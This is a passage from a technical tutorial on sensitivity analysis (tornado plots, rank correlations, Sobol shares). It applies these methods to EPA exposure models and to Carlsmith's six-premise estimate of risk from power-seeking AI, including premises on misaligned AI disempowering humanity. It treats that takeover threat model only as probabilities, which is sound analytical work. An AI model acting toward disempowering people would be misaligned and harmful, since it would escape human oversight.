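EPA also allows the range divided by the mean in place of the CV. Water intake has a CV of 0.58 and a ratio of 0.87, so its score is 0.50, the highest in EPA's example. The fraction absorbed from water follows with 0.44, then body weight with −0.14. Exposure frequency, which ranks first by ratio, drops to fourth with 0.13, and the two soil inputs score 0.10 or less. Duration has the largest CV, 2.21, but its ratio is 0, so its score is also 0.

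For the six premises every ratio is 1, so the score is just the CV from the running example.

| Premise | Ratio, worded as true | Ratio, worded as false | Size of score in either wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 1 | −0.54 | 0.33 |
| 2. Incentives | 1 | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 1 | −1.50 | 0.55 |
| 4. Damage | 1 | −0.54 | 0.33 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 1 | −1.50 | 0.55 |
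| 6. Catastrophe | 1 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

The score breaks the tie, and its size is the same whether a premise is worded as true or as false. A premise and its opposite have the same standard deviation, s. Worded as false, the premise has a ratio of −q / p and a CV of s / q. Their product is −s / p, the original score with the sign reversed. For the last premise, multiplying the small ratio of −0.05 by the large CV of 1.95 gives −0.10.

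But the score is only as reliable as the spreads used to compute it. EPA took the CV for water intake from a distribution that describes real people. In the running example, though, the relative spreads depend only on Carlsmith's probabilities, so the score only ranks the premises by how unlikely he thought they were.

Changing the formula could raise the last premise's score only to a limited extent. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m cannot have a variance above m(1 − m), so its CV cannot exceed √((1 − m) / m). At a mean of 95 per cent the limit is 0.23, less than half the score of alignment difficulty, and a premise reaches it only if its distribution puts all the weight on 0 and 1. Someone who thinks the last premise deserves more attention than alignment difficulty would therefore have to dispute the 95 per cent, because widening the distribution around it would not raise the score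 enough.

### Building a tornado plot

A tornado plot shows what happens to the result itself, in its own units, when each input moves from a low value to a high one. (EPA's appendix uses the name for a bar chart of rank correlations, which requires a simulation.) To make one for the running example:

1. Calculate the result with every premise at Carlsmith's value, which gives 5.1 per cent, and draw a vertical line there.
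2. Choose a low and a high value for each premise. Here they are 15 percentage points below and above Carlsmith's value, with a ceiling of 99 per cent.
3. Put the low value of one premise into the product, with the other five unchanged, and note the result. Do the same with the high value. Alignment difficulty at 25 per cent gives 3.2 per cent, and at 55 per cent it gives 7.1.
4. Draw a horizontal bar between those two results, return the premise to its original value and move on to the next.
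5. Sort the bars with the longest at the top, which produces the funnel shape that gives the plot its name.

| Premise | Values tried | Result at low value | Result at high value | Length of bar (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 25% to 55% | 3.2% | 7.1% | 3.9 |
| Disempowerment | 25% to 55% | 3.2% | 7.1% | 3.9 |
| Feasibility | 50% to 80% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 2.4 |
| Damage | 50% to 80% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 2.4 |
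| Incentives | 65% to 95% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 1.9 |
| Catastrophe | 80% to 99% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 1.0 |

These bars are easier to read than ratios or scores, and they show that a 15-point disagreement over alignment difficulty matters nearly four times as much as one over the last premise. They don't show the full range of possible results, because each one varies a single premise. No bar extends below 3 per cent or above 7, but the result is 0.8 per cent with all six premises at their low values and 18.2 per cent with all six at their high values.

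The reader also cannot recover that wider range by adding up the bars. The six movements to the left add up to 8.0 percentage points, which would take the result below zero, and the six to the right would take it only to 12.5 per cent. The model multiplies its inputs, so each increase enlarges the effect of the next. Raising both alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 55 per cent gives 9.7 per cent, more than adding the two separate increases would give.

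EPA warns that changing one input while holding another fixed can mislead when the two normally move together. Its example is varying people's skin area from minimum to maximum while keeping their weight fixed. The errors in Carlsmith's six probabilities may be linked in the same way, which would make it more likely that all six are too low at once.

### How the choice of ranges decides the order

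The 15-point step was arbitrary. If every premise moves by 20 per cent of its own value instead, the first five bars all run from 4.1 to 6.2 per cent, so the plot shows the same tie as the sensitivity ratios. The last premise cannot rise by that much, because its probability would be 114 per cent.

ITRC varied BioVapor's inputs in equal 20 per cent steps to give each the same relative range, and had similar problems. In its table, the porosity of the foundation cracks rises from 1.0 to 1.2, but porosity is a fraction of a volume and cannot exceed 1. The share of those cracks filled with water starts at 0, so a 20 per cent change leaves it at 0, yet the fact sheet lists this input as "not sensitive".

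The ranking can change with the index used, even when the ranges stay the same. ITRC ranks its inputs by an index of how far the results spread around their mean, which puts the airflow under the foundation slightly ahead of soil porosity. Another index on ITRC's list, the range of the results divided by the smallest result, is about 120 for porosity and 60 for airflow. ITRC acknowledges that rankings may depend on the index and the ranges, and suggests that some assessors may want to average the rankings from several indices.

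The lengths of the bars also depend on how finely the author divides the argument. Carlsmith's appendix contains a version with three premises: feasibility at 65 per cent, alignment difficulty at 35 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that the systems people deploy then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The result, 4.6 per cent, is close to the original. But with the same 15-point steps, the last premise now has the longest bar, from 1.1 to 8.0 per cent, because it combines three of the original premises.

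An assessor can avoid some of this arbitrariness by taking the ranges from published estimates that disagree. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for each premise. Carlsmith's post *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their median forecasts from May 2023. In the next table, each bar runs from 5.1 per cent to the result of replacing one of Carlsmith's numbers with the superforecasters' median.

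| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Result after replacing this number | Length of bar (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% | 4.5 |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% | 3.0 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 7.4% | 2.3 |
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 6.3% | 1.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% | 0.6 |

The last premise has moved from the bottom of the plot to third place, and alignment difficulty has moved from joint first to fourth. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They disagreed with him about what would happen after systems went wrong, and most of all about whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to a permanent loss of control.

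This ranking is more useful than one from equal steps because it shows where people actually disagree, but the bars represent different kinds of dispute. Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and cites this as a reason he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Further evidence about AI could shorten the bar for damage, but it's hard to see what evidence would shorten a bar that reflects a disagreement about what makes a future good.

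Replacing all six numbers at once gives 0.2 per cent, about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's figure. Ratios explain this gap better than differences, because the ratios for the separate premises multiply exactly to the overall ratio. The superforecasters' numbers divide the result by 8 for disempowerment, 2.6 for damage and 2.4 for the last premise, while their three higher numbers together double it. If the plot is drawn on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the bars add up. The superforecasters' own overall estimate was 1 per cent, five times the product of their medians. The medians for each premise need not multiply to the median of people's overall answers.

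Published ranges also depend on whom the assessor asks. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model that members of the MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) built on Carlsmith's premises. They remark that two experts on AI risk may put the same probability at 15 and 80 per cent, a gap that would be unusual between weather forecasters. If the premise were alignment difficulty, its bar would run from 1.9 to 10.3 per cent, more than twice the length of the bar for a 15-point step.

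The MTAIR model also includes estimates from the AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Their median probability of catastrophe was about 9 per cent, and a curve fitted to their answers implies that about a tenth of such experts would put it above 17 per cent. No single change to Carlsmith's numbers can raise the result that far. Even setting the probability of alignment difficulty or of disempowerment to 100 per cent raises it only to 12.8 per cent. Anyone who reaches 17 per cent through the six premises must therefore differ from Carlsmith on at least two of them, and a plot that changes one premise at a time cannot show such a view.

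## Rank correlations between inputs and the result

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once and stores thousands of rows, each with one drawn value for every input and the result those values produced. An assessor can then check, for each input, whether high values tended to occur in the same rows as high results. The usual measure is a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, which the assessor can calculate without running the model again.

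### Two coefficients worked by hand

Here are five invented runs of the example. The other five premises also varied between runs, so the result does not rise steadily with alignment difficulty.

| Run | Alignment difficulty | Result | Rank of input | Rank of result | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 4% | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 40% | 2% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
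| D | 50% | 6% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 70% | 27% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x is the input, y is the result, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Alignment difficulty averages 40, so its deviations are −30, −10, 0, 10 and 30. The results average 8, with deviations of −7, −4, −6, −2 and 19. Multiplying the deviations in pairs gives 210, 40, 0, −20 and 570, which add up to 800. The squared deviations add up to 2,000 for the input and 466 for the result, so r = 800 / √(2,000 × 466) = 0.83.

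Spearman's coefficient, the rank correlation, is Pearson's coefficient applied to the ranks. If no two values are equal, it simplifies to

rₛ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference in rank and n is the number of runs. The squared differences add up to 2, so rₛ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

If run E's result had been 12 per cent instead of 27, Pearson's coefficient would have been 0.90 instead of 0.83, because the points would have lain closer to a straight line. Spearman's coefficient would still have been 0.90, because run E would still have had the highest result. Spearman's coefficient is also the same whether the assessor writes the result as a percentage, as odds or as a logarithm, because all three put the runs in the same order.

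Rank correlations therefore suit relationships that are curved but never change direction. For example, if a result equals the fourth power of an input drawn uniformly between 0 and 5, the input determines the result completely. Pearson's coefficient is only 0.87 because the relationship is not a straight line, while Spearman's coefficient is 1.

Both coefficients contain sampling noise. Helton and Davis (2001), in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, note that the coefficient for an input unrelated to the result scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n runs, which is 0.1 for 100 runs and 0.014 for 5,000. In one of their tests, the result was the sum of three inputs, each with a range three times as wide as the last. The narrowest input had a true correlation of about 0.1 with the result, which a sample of 1,000 runs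 detected and a sample of 100 did not.

### EPA's simulation of the hazard index

EPA ran 5,000 iterations of its hazard index in Crystal Ball, a commercial simulation package. The agency used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into equally likely slices and draws one value from each, so the draws cover the whole distribution evenly.

| Input | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
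| Water intake | 0.644 | 0.603 |
| Fraction absorbed from water | 0.583 | 0.666 |
| Body weight | −0.216 | −0.229 |
| Exposure frequency | 0.174 | 0.167 |
| Fraction absorbed from soil | 0.109 | 0.149 |
| Soil intake | 0.061 | 0.099 |
| Exposure duration | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Body weight has a negative coefficient because heavier people receive a smaller dose per kilogram. Duration cancels out of the equation, so its coefficient of 0.010 is sampling noise, about as large as one would expect from 5,000 runs. Exposure frequency, which had the highest sensitivity ratio, ranks fourth.

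The two coefficients rank different inputs first. EPA suggests that this may reflect the shapes of the distributions. Water intake has a lognormal distribution with no upper limit, so a few simulated people drink very large amounts. Those draws raise Pearson's coefficient but have less effect on the rank correlation. The absorbed fraction has a beta distribution and cannot exceed 1.

Low draws probably matter as well. In one run in twenty, the fraction absorbed from water is below about a quarter of its average, which reduces the dose from water in the same proportion. On a logarithmic scale, the absorbed fraction has a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for water intake. Pearson's coefficient gives little weight to these low doses because they all lie close to zero, but they occupy many places in the ranking. An assessor concerned about the size of the largest doses therefore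 has some reason to put water intake first, though the rank order better describes the population as a whole.

Readers should take the appendix's numbers from its table rather than its text. The text gives the absorbed fraction's rank correlation as 0.603, which is the table's figure for water intake. It also ranks exposure frequency above body weight by Spearman correlation, while the table has them the other way round.

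EPA then draws the rank correlations as a bar chart, which it says is sometimes called a tornado plot. Bars for positive correlations run to the right of zero and bars for negative ones to the left, with the longest at the top. The chart looks like a tornado plot of swings in the result, but its bars show correlations instead. A bar of 0.67 for absorbed fraction means that the order of the runs by absorbed fraction resembles their order by hazard index fairly closely. It does not show how much the hazard index moves. Readers can tell the two kinds of plot apart by checking the horizontal axis.

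### The six premises

For a product of independent inputs, Pearson's coefficient between an input and the result equals the input's coefficient of variation (CV) divided by the result's. In the running example, alignment difficulty has a CV of 0.548 and the result has a CV of √1.20, or 1.095, so their correlation is 0.548 / 1.095 = 0.50.

| Premise | CV | Pearson correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|
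| 3. Alignment difficulty | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1. Feasibility | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 4. Damage | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2. Incentives | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The same rule roughly reproduces the figures from EPA's simulation. For the water pathway alone, it gives 0.67 for intake and 0.58 for the absorbed fraction. Spearman's coefficients have no such simple formula, but they rank the premises in the same order and are a little over 0.5 for the top two.

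These correlations are the sensitivity scores divided by a constant, so they rank the premises in the same order and have the same weakness. When a model is a plain product of independent inputs, the correlations add nothing to the table of spreads. They become useful when a model has branches, sums or dependent inputs, and nobody can work out the ranking from the equation.

Rank correlations remove the wording problem that affected sensitivity ratios. Restating a premise as its opposite, or reporting the chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of the chance of suffering it, reverses the correlation's sign but doesn't change its size.

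But an input's correlation depends on everything else that varies in the model. Suppose someone is much less sure about alignment difficulty and lowers its a + b from 4 to 1, which spreads the draws far more widely around 40 per cent. The correlation for alignment difficulty rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and the correlation for disempowerment falls from 0.50 to 0.39, although that premise hasn't changed. If the model instead fixes five premises and draws only the last, that premise has a correlation of 1, even though it had the shortest bar in the plot of 15-point steps. Correlations rank the inputs within one model, so comparing the coefficients from two people's models can be misleading.

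### Where correlations fail

Both coefficients assume that the result only rises or only falls as an input increases. Helton and Davis tested what happens when this is false. In one of their problems, a product of eight terms, the result follows a V shape as the most important input increases. Neither coefficient showed any effect of that input, with 100 runs or with 1,000. In another problem, the result depends on the square of the sine of the second input, so it rises and falls repeatedly. Again, 1,000 runs showed no sign of a correlation.

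The speed of AI progress could behave like this in a model of catastrophe. Very fast progress leaves little time to make systems safe. Very slow progress could also be dangerous, if it gives more developers time to catch up and some of them are careless. Suppose speed, s, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the probability of the damage premise is

0.5 + 1.8 × (s − 0.5)²

The premise then averages 65 per cent, as in Carlsmith's estimate, but rises from 50 per cent at medium speed to 95 per cent at either extreme. With the other five premises at Carlsmith's values, the result is 4.0 per cent at medium speed and 7.5 per cent at the extremes. Moving from medium speed to either extreme therefore nearly doubles the risk, but the Pearson and Spearman correlations between speed and the result are both exactly zero.

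One remedy is to sort the runs by the input, cut them into equal groups and compare the average result in each. With five groups, the averages in this example are 6.3, 4.6, 4.0, 4.6 and 6.3 per cent, so the result falls and then rises as the input increases. Helton and Davis used a formal test based on this idea, and it found the input with a V-shaped effect with only 100 runs. They also divided both the input and the result into ranges and counted the runs in each cell of the grid. With 1,000 runs, this detected an input that changed the spread of the results but not their average, which comparing averages cannot reliably do.

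A correlation can also miss an input that sets the weights on different scenarios. Suppose a model splits the future into two cases, one in which a single company leads AI development and one in which several race. If p is the probability of a single leader, the risk is p × A + (1 − p) × B, where A and B are the risks in the two cases. Raising p raises the result in runs where A is larger and lowers it in runs where B is larger. If A and B have the same average and are drawn independently of p, these effects cancel and the Pearson correlation between p and the result is zero. Yet p might still matter a great deal to anyone with a firm view on which case is more dangerous.

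Thresholds weaken correlations without eliminating them. For example, an input drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 could have no effect until it passes 0.95, when catastrophe becomes certain. It alone would determine the outcome of every run, but its Pearson and Spearman correlations with the outcome would both be only 0.38, lower than the Pearson correlation for alignment difficulty in the running example.

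None of these failures can occur in the six-premise product, because raising the probability of any premise always raises the result. They are a risk in larger models, particularly those that use a single background quantity, such as speed, in several steps.

### Scatterplots and a missed input

The simplest protection is a scatterplot with one dot for each run, the input on one axis and the result on the other. In EPA's example, the hazard index clearly rises with water intake but shows no trend with soil intake. The fitted line for water intake implies a Pearson correlation of 0.69, against 0.64 for the full simulation, but the plots contain only 250 draws and the difference is ordinary sampling noise.

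Kleijnen and Helton's *Statistical Analyses of Scatterplots to Identify Important Factors in Large-Scale Simulations* shows why the plots are worth making. It examines a model of gas and brine moving around the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for radioactive waste. Each run took four to five hours, and the analysts had 300 runs. They fitted linear equations to predict each result from several inputs, first using the values and then using the ranks.

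The next table shows R² for those equations and for two of the test problems from Helton and Davis. R² is 0 if a fit explains none of the variation in the result and 1 if the fit is perfect. With a single input, it is the square of the correlation.

| Result | Fit using values | Fit using ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Test problem: x₁ + x₂⁴, predicted from x₂ | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Test problem: exponential function of six inputs | 0.75 | 0.94 |
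| Repository: pressure, undisturbed | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Repository: brine inflow, undisturbed | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Repository: brine saturation after drilling | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Repository: pressure after drilling | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Using ranks makes no difference where the relationship is nearly a straight line, as with the undisturbed pressure, but helps a great deal where it is curved, as with brine inflow. The last two rows concern a scenario in which someone drills into the waste after 1,000 years. For brine saturation, the permeability of the borehole (how easily fluid passes through it) largely determines whether the value is high, and a second input, related to gas in the waste, determines how high. This is the kind of threshold described above, and even ranks capture only part of its effect.

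The last row is the most worrying. Both fits for the pressure after drilling included three properties of the surrounding rock and explained about a fifth of the spread. The analysts then looked through the scatterplots for the remaining inputs one by one and found that borehole permeability, which neither fit had included, dominated the result. Kleijnen and Helton called this "disconcerting". They attributed the odd shape of the permeability plot to gas flowing up the borehole while brine flowed down it.

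The low R² was a warning, because a ranking of inputs deserves little trust when the straight-line fit to the ranks explains only a fifth of the spread. Assessors could easily report R² next to every chart of rank correlations. Kleijnen and Helton recommend a sequence of tests that starts with correlations on values and on ranks, then compares group averages and group spreads, and finally checks for any departure from randomness.

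### Partial rank correlation

Some assessors report partial rank correlations instead. These are meant to isolate the link between one input and the result after removing the effects of all the others. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace every value with its rank.
2. Fit a straight-line equation that predicts the chosen input from all the other inputs, and keep the errors.
3. Fit another that predicts the result from those same other inputs, and keep the errors.
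4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors.

Partial rank correlation is useful when the simulation draws correlated values for some inputs. An input with no influence of its own will have a high ordinary rank correlation with the result if it tends to rise and fall with an input that matters. Partial rank correlation largely removes this effect.

Partial correlations are less suitable for ranking inputs by importance. Helton and Davis tested a sum of three inputs with 100 runs, and the ordinary Pearson correlations were 0.94, 0.32 and 0.07. The partial correlations were all 1.00, because once the effects of any two inputs are removed, the third explains all the remaining variation. Helton and Davis conclude that for a linear model the partial coefficients give no information about importance. With 1,000 runs of the exponential problem in the table above, the ordinary rank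 correlations were 0.60 for the strongest input and about 0.35 for the other five, while the partial rank correlations were 0.95 and about 0.88.

Taking logarithms turns Carlsmith's product into a sum, so partial correlations between the logarithms would be exactly 1 for all six premises, the same tie that the sensitivity ratios produced. Using ranks breaks the tie, but mainly because ranks fit the product imperfectly. A long bar on a chart of partial rank correlations means that the input has a consistent effect on the result, though that effect may be very small.

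### Comparing the high-risk runs with the rest

Regulators use the upper percentiles of the result for their decisions, and the inputs that matter most there may not be the ones that matter most overall. EPA suggests sorting the runs by result, keeping those above, for example, the 90th percentile, and repeating the sensitivity analysis on them. It considers a difference most likely when the input distributions are highly skewed. In its hazard index example, the ranking of inputs stayed the same.

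Correlations within the top tenth need care because selecting those runs changes the relationships between inputs, even if the simulation drew them independently. A run with a low value for disempowerment can reach the top tenth only if its other premises are high, so the premises become negatively correlated within the group. Their correlations with the result also tend to shrink, because the group covers a narrower range of values.

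Another approach avoids this problem by dividing the runs into high-risk ones and the rest, then checking whether an input's values are distributed differently in the two groups. If they are, the input probably helps to produce high risks. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the difference by finding the share of runs in each group at or below every possible value of the input. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Because the test compares whole distributions, it can detect an input that produces high risks at both ends of its range, such as the speed of progress in the earlier example.

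EPA warns that a Monte Carlo simulation usually gives this test a very large sample, which makes a positive result more likely. With 5,000 runs, of which 500 are high-risk, any gap above about 0.064 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 50,000 runs, the threshold falls to about 0.02. An assessor can therefore make almost any input with some influence significant by adding runs, so the size of the gap is a better guide than its statistical significance.

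One can make a similar comparison by hand in the running example, weighting each run by its result instead of separating the high-risk runs. A run with a result of 20 per cent then counts ten times as much as one with 2 per cent. This weighting raises the averages for alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40 to 52 per cent each, for feasibility and damage from 65 to 72, for incentives from 80 to 84, and for the last premise from 95 to 96. The high-risk runs therefore differ from the others mainly in their values for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which also had the highest correlations.

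Bates applied the same technique to a simulation that combined survey respondents' answers at random. Bates compared runs with a risk of catastrophe below 3 per cent, called safe worlds, with runs above 35 per cent, the dangerous ones, and plotted how often different values of each premise occurred in each group. The two curves for incentives were almost identical, so that premise did not separate the groups. Low values of alignment difficulty, however, were common in safe worlds and almost absent from dangerous ones.

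The essay is inconsistent about which premise separated the groups best. Its summary and conclusion both name the difficulty of alignment as the best early sign of which kind of world we live in, but the discussion below the plots picks out two other premises. The first is whether people will refrain from deliberately giving AI a catastrophic task, where a probability of about 60 per cent divided the groups. The second is whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity, where the dividing line was about 50 per cent. Bates considers the second more relevant, because AI used deliberately to kill people would also be a disaster.

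Calculating a number for each premise, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap, would have shown which of these claims the simulation supports. Bates instead relied on the shapes of the curves, while warning that they are "horrifically easy to misinterpret" by eye because the two groups differ in size. For example, if half of all runs are safe and a tenth are dangerous, a value three times as common among dangerous runs will still come from a safe run more often than from a dangerous one.

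In this simulation, a low value for alignment difficulty is one respondent's low answer, so the plots identify the questions on which disagreement between respondents most affects the result. Bates instead treats each run as a world we might live in, and recommends spending more on finding out which kind it is. The questions the plots identify may be good ones to research, but we cannot tell from the survey answers whether research would resolve them.

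## Contribution to variance

A rank correlation of 0.60 means little to a manager who wants to know how much of the uncertainty comes from each input. Simulation software therefore offers a second chart, usually labeled "contribution to variance", that gives each input a percentage. At least three different calculations go by that name, and they can rank the same inputs differently.

### Three calculations that share a name

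Crystal Ball, the package that EPA used for its hazard index, approximates each input's contribution to variance by squaring its rank correlation and dividing by the sum of the squares for all the inputs. The fraction of the chemical absorbed from water had a rank correlation of 0.666, which gives a square of 0.444. The squares add up to 0.920, so the fraction absorbed contributes 0.444 / 0.920, or 48.3 per cent. Water intake contributes 39.5 per cent, body weight 5.7, exposure frequency 3.0 and the two soil inputs 3.5 between them.

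These figures add up to 100 per cent only because the program divides them by their own total. They also reflect how the runs rank by hazard index, but not how far apart the values are. Oracle's *How Crystal Ball Calculates Sensitivity* describes the method as an approximation that is "not precisely a variance decomposition".

EPA separates this short cut from the relative partial sum of squares, which comes from regression. The assessor fits a straight-line equation that predicts the result from all the inputs, then fits it again with one input left out:

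share of input i = (explained by all inputs − explained without input i) / total variation

These shares need not add up to 100 per cent. They are reliable only if the straight-line equation fits well, so EPA suggests checking that its R² is close to 1. They can also mislead when inputs overlap. If two inputs are nearly identical, each gets a share near zero, because removing it barely changes the fit while the other remains.

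Crystal Ball does not calculate this measure. Lumivero's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a help page for the rival package @RISK, lists "Contribution to Variance" separately from rank correlation and describes it as a fraction of the output's variance. Two reports may therefore use the same label for different calculations.

The third approach needs neither ranks nor a straight line. Suppose someone could tell you the true value of one input. The result would still vary because of the other inputs, but usually by less. The first-order share is the average reduction:

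first-order share = 1 − E(Var[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Var[Y | Xᵢ] is the variance left in the result Y once you know the input Xᵢ, and E averages it over the possible values of Xᵢ. The total share starts from the opposite end, and measures how much variance remains, on average, when you know every input except Xᵢ:

total share = E(Var[Y | every input except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) credits the first-order share to Sobol in 1993 and the total share to Homma and Saltelli in 1996. People often call both of them Sobol indices. The gap between an input's two shares measures its joint effects, which arise when its influence depends on the value of another input. Each joint effect counts towards the total share of every input involved, so total shares can add up to more than 100 per cent.

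### What these shares detect, and what they cost

Sobol shares can reveal influential inputs that correlations miss. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Survey of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, returned to the test problem in which the result depends on the square of the sine of the second input. Correlations had not detected that input's influence after 1,000 runs, but its first-order share is 44 per cent of the variance, the largest share among the three inputs.

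The third input in that problem has a first-order share of zero and a total share of 24 per cent. It changes the size of the first input's effect, but that effect is as likely to be negative as positive, so learning the third input alone doesn't change the expected result.

An input that sets the weights on two scenarios behaves the same way. In the earlier example, the risk was p × A + (1 − p) × B, where p is the chance that a single company leads AI development and A and B are the risks with and without such a leader. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and A and B have the same distribution, p has a first-order share of zero but a total share of 25 per cent. The speed of AI progress had a correlation of exactly zero with the result, but it has a first-order share of 4 per cent and a total share of 8 per cent when the other five premises vary as in the running example.

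The computer estimates these shares by comparing pairs of runs. To find a first-order share, it pairs runs that have the same value for one input and fresh draws for all the others. The more similar the paired results tend to be, the larger the share. To find a total share, it pairs runs that differ in only one input and measures how far apart the results are.

Estimating these shares takes many runs. With 100 draws, Helton and colleagues obtained a first-order share of −24 per cent for the third input, which is impossible. With 10,000 draws, every share was within 3 percentage points of its value with a million. Estimating both shares for every input takes n + 2 runs per draw, where n is the number of inputs. The model of the US radioactive waste repository has 31 uncertain inputs and takes at least four hours to run, so even 1,000 draws would occupy one computer for at least 15 years. For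 Carlsmith's six premises, the simulation takes very little computation, and algebra makes it unnecessary.

### Exact shares for a product

When a result is the product of independent inputs, dividing each input by its mean gives it a mean of 1 and a variance equal to its squared CV, written cᵢ² for input i. P is the product of (1 + cᵢ²) over all the inputs.

1. The average of an input's square is its variance plus its squared mean, or 1 + cᵢ². For independent inputs these averages multiply, so the average of the squared result is P. The result itself averages 1, so its variance is P − 1.
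2. Suppose you know input i. The others still average 1, so the result you expect equals the value of input i, and that expectation has a variance of cᵢ². The first-order share is therefore cᵢ² / (P − 1).
3. Suppose you know every input except i. The result you expect is the product of the others, which has a variance of P / (1 + cᵢ²) − 1. Subtracting this from P − 1 leaves P × cᵢ² / (1 + cᵢ²). The total share is therefore [cᵢ² / (1 + cᵢ²)] × P / (P − 1).

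*Higher order Sobol' indices* (2013) gives the variance components of a product in general form and reaches the same conclusion, that the coefficients of variation "govern importance". Here the squared Pearson correlation equals the first-order share, because the expected result rises linearly with each input. The regression measure also equals that share if the inputs are independent.

EPA's hazard index is a check on this. In the water pathway, the squared CVs are 0.333 for intake, 0.25 for the fraction absorbed, 0.027 for body weight and 0.018 for exposure frequency. (Body weight is in the denominator, but a lognormal quantity and its reciprocal have the same CV.) P is 1.74, so the variance is 0.74. The table compares the exact shares for this pathway with the figures from EPA's simulation of the whole index.

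| Input | Crystal Ball's contribution | Squared Pearson correlation | Exact first-order share, water only | Exact total share, water only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction absorbed from water | 48.3% | 34.0% | 34% | 47% |
| Water intake | 39.5% | 41.4% | 45% | 59% |
| Body weight | 5.7% | 4.7% | 4% | 6% |
| Exposure frequency | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2% | 4% |
| Two soil inputs together | 3.5% | 1.6% | – | – |
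| Sum | 100% | 84.7% | 85% | 116% |

The exact first-order shares are close to the squared Pearson correlations. Including soil lowers the exact shares slightly, to 43 per cent for intake and 32 per cent for the fraction absorbed. This assumes a soil concentration of about 200 milligrams per kilogram, the value that EPA's printed soil index implies.

Crystal Ball's column ranks the fraction absorbed well above water intake, although intake contributes more to the variance. The same reversal appeared between the two correlation coefficients. Rescaling to 100 per cent also hides the 15 per cent of the variance that no input explains alone. About 11 of those 15 percentage points come from the interaction between intake and absorption, since someone who drinks a lot and absorbs a large fraction receives a much larger dose than the sum of the two separate effects.

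### Shares for the six premises

The running example has a P of 2.20, so its variance is 1.20 on this scale.

| Premise | Squared CV | First-order share | Total share | First-order share rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 0.300 | 25% | 42% | 34% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.300 | 25% | 42% | 34% |
| 1. Feasibility | 0.108 | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| 4. Damage | 0.108 | 9% | 18% | 12% |
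| 2. Incentives | 0.050 | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.011 | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The first-order shares add up to 73 per cent, and the other 27 per cent comes from joint effects. Joint effects are larger here than in the water example because four of the premises have sizeable relative spreads, while only two of the water inputs do. Settling both alignment difficulty and disempowerment would remove 57 per cent of the variance, more than the 50 per cent from adding their separate shares. A chart that rescales the first-order shares to total 100 per cent would show 68 per cent for the two together.

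Like correlations, these shares do not change if a premise is replaced by its opposite, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. They are also the same for the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it.

These shares depend heavily on the spreads. Suppose an assessor gives the superforecasters' 5 per cent for disempowerment an even chance of being right, and otherwise puts the figure at 75 per cent. The mean is still 40 per cent, so the estimate of catastrophe is still 5.1 per cent. But the squared CV of disempowerment rises from 0.30 to 0.77, its first-order share from 25 to 39 per cent, and its total share from 42 to 65 per cent. The first-order share of alignment difficulty falls from 25 to 15 per cent, although the evidence about alignment is unchanged.

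### Why a fixed input has no share

An input that the assessor enters as a single number does not vary between runs, so every measure described here gives it zero. In EPA's example, the concentration in water is fixed at 40 milligrams per litre and contributes nothing to the variance. EPA warns that this does not mean concentration is unimportant, and doubling it would raise the high-end hazard index from 1.17 to 2.19.

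The same thing can happen gradually when an expert is too confident. Suppose the expert on alignment difficulty is sure that the probability is about 40 per cent, and the assessor represents this by raising a + b from 4 to 99. The standard deviation falls from 22 percentage points to 5, and the first-order share falls from 25 per cent to 2. Disempowerment now has the largest share, at 42 per cent. Yet if the right figure is 60 per cent, correcting it raises the estimate of catastrophe by half, just as it would with the wider distribution. The chart ranks premises by how much doubt people admit to, so an overconfident expert's premise looks unimportant.

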